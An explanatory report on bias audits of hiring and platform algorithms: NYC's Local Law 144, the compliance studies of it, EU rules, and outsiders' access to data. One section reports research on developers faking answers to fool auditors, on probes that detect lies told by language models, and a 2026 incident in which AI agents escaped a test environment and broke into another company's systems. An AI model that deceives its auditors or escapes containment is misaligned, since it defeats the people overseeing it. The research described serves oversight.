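Whether an employer must audit a tool depends partly on what "substantially assist" means. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. So an employer whose software ranks 1,000 applicants can stay outside the law by giving the ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion, while an employer that gives the same software's ranking the most weight might have to audit it.

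An auditor isn't independent if they work for the employer or the vendor (the firm that makes or sells the tool), if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a significant financial interest in either company. The fee for the audit evidently doesn't count as one, since the law depends on employers hiring auditors. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Vendors have no duties under the law, but they may commission an audit for their customers to use.

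Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on the audit's results. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied, though other laws against discrimination still apply. One that skips the audit risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. The employer therefore no longer decides whether an audit happens or whether the public sees it, but it still chooses the auditor, supplies most of the data and decides on a remedy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

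The required calculation can also miss a disparity, because the scoring rate is the share of each group that scores above the median, and an employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median (the figures are invented). The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

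### Employers that publish nothing

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits as job seekers would (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

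| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden a bad result, so these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

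The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Even so, a law that relies on public disclosure isn't working well if trained searchers usually find nothing in half an hour.

The audits that did appear looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues thought it unlikely that almost none of the employers used a tool with a ratio below 0.8, though the tools may have been mostly fair by this measure. In a related study, auditors had said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories,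 though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

Fear of lawsuits can keep employers quiet here too. Employers that stay silent risk a fine of at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can cost much more. But the one settlement they cite was for only $365,000, so the chance of being fined may matter more than the size of the fine. As far as Wright and colleagues knew, nobody had complained to the city.

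One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. That may be the law's clearest effect on what an employer does, and Wright and colleagues count it as a possible benefit. But the recruiters who replace the tools may also discriminate.

### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but didn't think it was an effective way to audit hiring tools. One compared the law to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful".

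The auditors' most practical complaint was about data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to share them. They described vendors that resisted and non-disclosure agreements that blocked access. Some clients supplied little data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. That is sensible for a client that wants to find an innocent explanation, but it means the effort put into an audit can depend on whether the early results look bad.

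Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing records. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the interviews don't show that anyone else did. But auditors did report some poor practice, such as people still inferring race and sex from names despite the ban. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

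The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some offered advice on reducing bias along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, a rule that followed the Enron scandal. Two interviewees said that helping companies with responsible AI more broadly was more lucrative than auditing, so an auditor hoping for that work has a reason not to upset the client.

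But strict separation can make an audit worse, according to one auditor who needed to work closely with clients on how they kept their data. Another group of interviewees thought the law had at least made companies document their systems and talk about them. Both claims are plausible, though they come from people who sell audits. Some employers went much further and had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent of the team using the tool. The city's guide rules this out, since no one who works for the employer counts as independent.

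Job applicants had little influence on the rules. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments the city received in its last consultation round and found that labour organisations were poorly represented. Vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over audits, and one employment platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. The city kept the requirement for an independent auditor, but it also kept the "substantially assist" test, which civil society groups wanted to remove. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they weren't neutral observers. One interviewee said applicants' needs differed so much from a business's that an auditor couldn't be expected to satisfy both.

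### What 116 published audits contain

More audits were available by November 2024, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every one they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, by 11 auditing organisations. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had an audit they could find. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the work.

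| What the audits reported or left out | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use that the researchers could find | 86% |
| No job or position that the researchers could identify | 62% |

The first row looks inconsistent with *Null Compliance*, where nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but the samples differ and the 53% is a share of audits, not ratios. An audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio puts it in the 53%. If 3% of ratios were low and each audit had 20 of them, nearly half of all audits would contain at least one by chance. The 53% is therefore better evidence that low ratios get published than that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men and women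 overall.

The second row should be impossible, because the city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate and so can't produce a ratio greater than 1. Auditors got higher numbers because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance when the group with the highest rate was very small. Because auditors can interpret the formula differently, readers can't safely compare one employer's ratios with another's.

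Missing data is a bigger problem. Several audits lacked the race or sex of more applicants than they included. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by asking what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* got through, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

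In a hypothetical audit, the tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and the most-selected group's rate is 50%, so the published ratio is 0.90. That ratio excludes another 50 applicants whose race is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

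On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have a true value below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure seems more useful, but it is still a worst case and not an estimate of how many tools have a low ratio. The calculation does show that a published ratio of 0.90 may be compatible with a serious disparity.

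Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores should show no bias, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither method is obviously illegal, because the city decided not to set requirements for test data in a new field.

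Pooling also made it hard to tell which employer's conduct an audit described. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue's tools appeared to share some underlying results. This may be within the rules, but a JetBlue applicant reading the report can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue. The other employers' figures could hide a low ratio at one employer, just as pymetrics' pooled results hid disparities in particular jobs.

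Even so, companies made strong claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which a tool had failed. Clients may not have published failed audits, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, but an applicant couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

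### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and reported in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the public could find the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Some of the potential violations might turn out to be harmless. But the city had taken its list of companies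 from the research at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the list included only companies that had published something and left out employers that had ignored the law altogether.

The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

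DLA Piper reports that city staff hadn't used their own workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's report, the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no such power.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up its own process for finding violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because people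 will rarely have grounds to complain about an employer that publishes nothing.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent.

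In late August 2026, the department's page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no penalties or new rules and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The city council has meanwhile passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### Two European models

The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets companies hire their auditors, but it imposes stricter requirements on both companies and auditors. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) calls this a third-party regime, though it is second-party in the same way as New York's because the platform chooses and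 pays the auditor.

The EU's AI Act relies on companies even more. Before selling hiring software, which the Act classes as high-risk, a developer must check that the software meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The developer does this itself, without an outside auditor, and the same applies to most of the other high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need an outside assessor if the developer hasn't fully applied recognised standards. Even then, the developer can usually choose the assessor.

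| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the system | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor | An auditor hired by the platform | The developer |
| Limits on conflicts of interest | No significant financial interest in the employer or vendor, and no part in making or using the tool | Also no related consulting for a year before or after, no more than 10 years in a row, and no fee that depends on the result | None, since there is no outside auditor |
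| What the public sees | Rates and impact ratios | The audit report and the platform's response, without confidential material | An entry in a register, but not the full assessment |
| What must follow a bad result | Nothing | The platform adopts the auditor's recommendations or explains why not | The developer fixes the problem before selling the system |

The Digital Services Act addresses several weaknesses in New York's law. Whether a platform must be audited depends on its number of users, so it can't exempt itself by changing how much weight it gives an algorithm. It must give the auditor the data needed for the audit. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will do in response. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

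Unlike New York's bias audits, these audits check whether the platform has met its legal duties, including the duty to assess risks to fundamental rights such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A platform could satisfy an auditor that its process for assessing those risks was reasonable without anyone publishing how its algorithm treats different groups. *Access Denied* (2025) points out that the EU's rules lacked concrete guidance on how to audit an algorithm, particularly while complying with data protection law. Without an agreed method, a platform can end up deciding how demanding its audit will be through its choice of auditor.

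The AI Act's self-assessment is a first-party audit at most, and it isn't designed mainly to measure bias, although developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But unlike Local Law 144, it puts the duty on the company that can change the software. Public authorities can also demand the documents and take a system off the market. A developer selling the same hiring tool in both cities would face a narrow public test in New York and a broad private one in Barcelona.

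Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

Auditing regimes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much it matters who pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian trial of pollution audits that Raji and colleagues cite in their case for independent auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

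The state of Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one.
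- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the tests properly.
- Independent engineers made "back-checks", returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard.

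The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The effect was modest, but it was a reduction in pollution itself and not only a change in the paperwork. Few studies of AI audits measure a comparable effect on harm.

Nobody has run such an experiment on bias audits, so applying the result to AI is an inference. The incentive is similar, because an employer in New York can choose its auditor, pays for the audit and would probably prefer a high impact ratio. A city could copy the experiment's design fairly closely. Employers would pay into a fund, the city would assign auditors at random, and a second team would recalculate a sample of the results from the original records. These back-checks should catch invented gender data and randomly generated scores without anyone having to settle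 what fairness means.

They would help less with disputes about method, such as whether to pool jobs or how to treat applicants of unknown race. The experiment also tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. A law that copied the fund but left out the back-checks might achieve much less.

The fall in emissions also depended on what happened after the audit. Gujarat's reports went to a regulator that could impose heavy penalties, including closing a plant, and tended to reserve them for the most serious violations. That would explain why the worst polluters cut back most. Under Local Law 144, the audit doesn't go to a regulator, there is no minimum impact ratio, and the employer can keep using the tool. Paying auditors differently might make New York's published ratios more accurate, but it would give employers little new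 reason to improve them.

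## Whether outsiders can get the data and access an audit needs

An auditor hired under New York's law may struggle to get records but has a client to ask for them, which communities, journalists and academics usually don't. They can test whatever the public can use, read whatever the company publishes, ask a regulator to order disclosure, or collect data from people who have used the system. These methods can often show, without the company's consent, that a system treats groups differently. They are much less useful for finding out why, or how many people the difference affects.

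### What outsiders can learn by testing

A community group can test whether a chatbot suggests lower salaries to people with certain names without the company's cooperation. It can send the same question thousands of times, changing only the name, and compare the answers. If the suggested salaries differ by more than chance would produce, the name affected them.

As with Sweeney's ads, the test would reveal a gap but not its cause. The group also wrote the questions itself, so a 3% gap doesn't show how many real users ask about salaries, mention their names or follow the advice.

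Testing a system by copying signals of identity works only for groups that names, photographs or ways of writing reveal. Many disabled or transgender users give no signal that a tester could copy, and an outsider can't compare real users' results by group if nobody recorded which group each user belongs to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that because New York bans guessing applicants' race or sex, the auditor has to leave out anyone who didn't report these characteristics, even if the hiring tool itself infers them.

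Many systems can't be tested from outside. A rejected job applicant sees one decision and can't resubmit the application to the employer's private software under another name. For hiring, insurance or welfare systems, the company or agency often has to grant an auditor even black-box access, the most limited kind.

### What each kind of access can prove

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should always get at least black-box access, because only the finished model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Other materials are useful but less conclusive.

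| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Groups that are missing or under-represented | The same data can produce models that behave very differently |
| Training procedure | What the developers told the system to aim for | The result also depends on the data and on random starting values |
| The model's structure, without its weights | Which inputs it takes and how its parts fit together | Models with the same structure can treat people differently |
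| The finished model | How it responds to any input the auditor chooses | The developers' reasons and working practices |

Facebook's news feed is an example of what auditors can learn from access to the training procedure. Around 2017, one of its formulas gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula in 2017 could have asked about the weighting, though the formula alone wouldn't have shown its effect.

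Outputs also rarely establish intent. Under much American law, blame depends partly on intent, so a community might prove a disparity and still lack the evidence for a particular legal claim.

A company that knows about a black-box test may respond to it differently than to ordinary use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore overstates the case for black-box access when it describes the results of such tests as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

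### How much access an audit needs

Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, has since helped measure how serious the problem is. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying three resources: the number of queries, how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, and the size of the "probe", a small neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the results.

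The fairness audits used 1,650 simple models trained to make yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' rates from 4 to 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a tool accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another, and an auditor submits *m* applications from each. The standard error of the measured gap, roughly the amount by which chance will typically shift it, is

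√(0.5 × 0.5 / *m* + 0.4 × 0.6 / *m*).

Suppose the true gap between two groups' approval rates is 10 percentage points. If an auditor has only 50 applications from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is also about 10 points, so the auditor could easily find no gap or one of 20 points. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals to get this precision.

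A community that wants to measure a gap might therefore do better to ask for a higher query limit, and money to pay for the queries, than for the model's weights. Companies should also find this easier to grant. However, the models in the experiment were tiny, with five inputs each, and the data was invented and always recorded the person's group. An audit of a chatbot would also need a rubric for judging its answers, which more queries can't supply.

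The second experiment is more worrying for outsiders. The developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it rated a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Full access to the model's internal layers raised the score to about 0.7 on average.

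Even with plenty of queries, an auditor could measure a disparity precisely and still be wrong if the company had faked some of the answers. A dishonest company could try to fake the internal data too, but it would have to keep many layers consistent with one another. Auditors therefore have a reason to want internal access even when they only need to measure a disparity, not explain it.

In a third experiment, on lies told by four large language models, even the probes with the most data and inside access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained to detect, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. Most of the benefit of inside access came from the first internal layer the auditor could see, so a regulator might get much of that benefit by requiring companies to open a small part of the model.

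Companies that grant access can also set terms for it. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. The investigation wasn't about bias, but a bias auditor working under the same terms would have little control over the audit's scope or publication.

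### What X's published code revealed

X gave outsiders a different kind of access by publishing code, and Bekavac and Mayer tested how much an auditor could do with it. A 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms found only one that had inspected source code directly.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of X's system by how much an outsider could inspect. For some parts, such as a rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old, X had published both the rule and its settings. For others, it had published the rule but not the settings. A third group only called a model or service outside the release, and for a few parts X had published only a name.

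The most useful discovery was that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of blue-checkmark subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. An outsider watching timelines might have noticed that subscribers reached more people, but couldn't easily have separated this boost from the popularity of their posts. The 2025 code no longer applies these explicit boosts. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, but X hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the checkmark raises a post's score or by how much.

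The code also contained 30 weights for ranking posts, all set to zero because X sets the real values elsewhere. An auditor can see that the system can use replies, likes and screenshots, but not which of them raise a post's ranking.

The biggest obstacle to a bias audit involves Grok, X's language model. When X switches this part of the system on, Grok attaches labels such as "spam" and "low quality" to posts, and filters can remove posts that have certain labels. The published code includes the filters but not the instructions given to Grok or its definitions of the labels. Suppose Grok labelled posts in a minority dialect as spam more often than similar posts in standard English. People who wrote in the dialect might notice that they were losing readers, and auditors could use the code to decide where to look, but they still couldn't tell how often Grok made the mistake. Even releasing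 the model might not be enough, because Grok could give a different answer if an auditor ran it again on the same post.

Published code can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that looked like further gaps but belonged to old code that the 2025 system no longer used. An auditor who hadn't checked for this could have accused X of practices it had abandoned. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published. X had made only two substantial updates to this repository since March 2023, while saying that it changed the algorithm every day or two. In January 2026 it published a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't examine.

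Even partial disclosure let researchers make much more precise requests. They could ask X for the 30 weights, the definition of spam, and the scores of matched posts with and without a checkmark, rather than for "the algorithm".

### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to refuse some of these requests. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary query access to work out features of a model, extract its training data, copy its abilities into a competing model or find ways around its safeguards. Someone who knows exactly which posts X removes as spam can write spam that stays up. Laws recognise some of these interests. For example, the section on risk assessments in California's privacy law doesn't require a business to reveal trade secrets.

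Privacy is the more serious concern when an audit needs records of real people. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz collected data on millions of Facebook users and their friends, most of whom had never agreed to take part, and the data went to a political consultancy. Platforms have good reason to fear a repeat, and records about race, health or sexuality could do more damage than most if misused.

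These reasons justify controlling access but not refusing it. A company can let auditors analyse records on a secure computer without taking copies, or send summaries of the kind Airbnb prepared for Project Lighthouse. The trade-secret argument is much weaker against a request to send 10,000 test applications than against a request for the model's weights. Vetting the auditor reduces the risk of misuse, but it also reveals to the company who is testing it. To limit this, an outside body could do the vetting and keep the auditor's accounts confidential.

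Some restrictions have little to do with protecting users. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Goanta and Iamnitchi, two academics who study social media, describe X's replacement for free access as heavily monetised. High prices are more likely to exclude community groups than data brokers.

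### Terms of service, suspended accounts and lawsuits

Outsiders who test a system without permission may break its terms of service, which often ban fake accounts or automated data collection. Audits of discrimination may need fake accounts to pose as matched applicants, and automated collection to gather enough results to rule out chance.

In the United States, researchers worried for years that breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Academics who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination sued the government over this. In 2020, a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms wouldn't by itself violate the Act. The ruling removed much of the criminal risk for such audits, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach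 of contract.

In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the tool broke its rules and put privacy at risk, while the researchers said they collected advertisements only from people who had agreed. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit the following year, but defending even an unsuccessful suit can be very expensive for a small organisation.

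There have been few such cases, but they may have discouraged many more audits than they stopped directly, though nobody can count the audits that people decided not to attempt. A tenants' association or youth group might give up after one warning letter because, unlike a university, it usually has no lawyers to advise it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company wouldn't sue them. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which it wouldn't suspend their accounts for the testing, and an independent body could help decide who qualified. The technical commitment matters because a company can end an audit overnight by suspending an account, without going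 to court.

A company that voluntarily offers a safe harbour can also withdraw it or interpret it narrowly. Deborah Raji, the lead researcher on *Outsider Oversight*, had earlier argued for protection in law. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji wanted to protect outside auditors from retaliation and have regulators arrange access for certified auditors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already has powers to obtain information from companies, could share its access with them. Raji described letting qualified representatives act for affected communities as "step zero". Requiring representatives to be qualified raises the same question as accreditation, because a community group might need protection most while it is still too small to obtain a certificate.

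A safe harbour would protect people who send test questions to a chatbot, but it wouldn't give them access to the chatbot's logs or data on how it treats real users.

### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. This right is separate from the yearly audits that platforms must commission. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, which under the Act include harm to the right to non-discrimination.

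The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, including Facebook, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026 as a very large search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, explains that ChatGPT was given this label because it can search the web and the Act has no category for large AI services. Researchers can now ask for data about ChatGPT, but still not about an employer's hiring software.

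There are two kinds of access, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and other material that anyone can see | Internal records, such as reports of abusive content |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research institution |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
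| Main conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a request no wider than the research needs | The same, plus a commitment to publish the results free of charge |

A community organisation can qualify for public data if it is doing research and can protect the data it receives. For non-public data, which would help most in finding causes, it will usually need a partner at a university or research institute. EU law defines a research institution by its main purpose, so a migrants' association that occasionally runs a study is unlikely to count as one.

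Such a partnership may also limit the community's control. The researcher must promise to publish, so the community can't insist on a veto over the results. The regulator may require everyone to analyse the data in a secure system run by the platform or another organisation. This protects users, but it doesn't give the community possession of the data, which First Nations demand under OCAP.

Platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold, but under the rules on EUR-Lex, these catalogues shouldn't limit what researchers may request. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request. Commercial interests aren't automatically a ground for refusing it, but they may justify stricter conditions, such as using a secure system.

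The process is demanding in practice. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the request on 19 February 2026.

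The application failed on five of seven points. The team hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, partly because some documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, the data and time periods requested, and how they would protect privacy when publishing. The team applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the decision fell under Irish law because TikTok is based in Ireland.

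Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They now describe the application as a legal procedure that a university should prepare with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. They applied before much of the official guidance existed, so later applicants may do better. But specialists at two universities failed to prove that they were researchers, so a community group with one academic partner will find the process hard.

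The system was still getting started in spring 2026. On 19 May, the European Commission met with the large platforms to help launch the first requests for data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In an undated briefing, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish law firm Matheson expected Coimisiún na Meán to issue an order for data before long, which suggests the regulator hadn't yet done so. The regulator has 80 working days to decide and can extend the deadline. The platform can then seek changes, ask for mediation or appeal, so it could replace the version of the algorithm that a request concerns before the dispute is settled.

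Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough, but platforms have been slow to provide that too. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. X has until January 2027 to do so, more than three years after these duties first applied to it.

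### Pooling members' own data

Communities can avoid much of this by pooling data their members already have. Each person may have only a few decisions, receipts or messages, but together these can reveal a pattern no single member could see. Members also know their own race, disability or gender identity, which the company may never have recorded. In the best-known examples, gig workers used this method to audit their pay.

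In 2020 Shipt, an American delivery company owned by Target, replaced a pay formula that its workers understood with one it didn't disclose. Some workers suspected a pay cut. Dana Calacci, a researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the Shipt worker Willy Solis and the organisation Coworker.org to build the Shipt Calculator. Well over 100 workers sent it screenshots of their pay receipts by text message, and software read the figures and compared them with what the old formula would have paid. Some workers were earning more, but about two in five were earning noticeably less.

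The comparison was possible because workers knew the old formula. They could show that the new formula paid many of them less without seeing it, but they couldn't explain how it set the pay for a particular delivery. The tool also let each worker check their own pay, and offering that is a better way to recruit people than asking them to donate data for somebody else's study.

Data protection law in the United Kingdom lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and union organisers to combine the records that 258 Uber drivers had obtained this way, which covered 1.5 million trips. They compared the periods before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", under which an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay separately. Afterwards, drivers earned less per hour,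 waited longer for jobs and had less predictable pay. Inequality between drivers increased, and Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%.

Both projects audited pay, not bias between groups. The Uber study shows that drivers' earnings became more unequal, but it does not show that the algorithm paid Black drivers less than white drivers or women less than men. The drivers also volunteered, and people who suspect they are losing money are probably more eager to join. Comparing records from before and after the change reduces this problem but does not remove it, because drivers whose pay had fallen might still have been more likely to take part.

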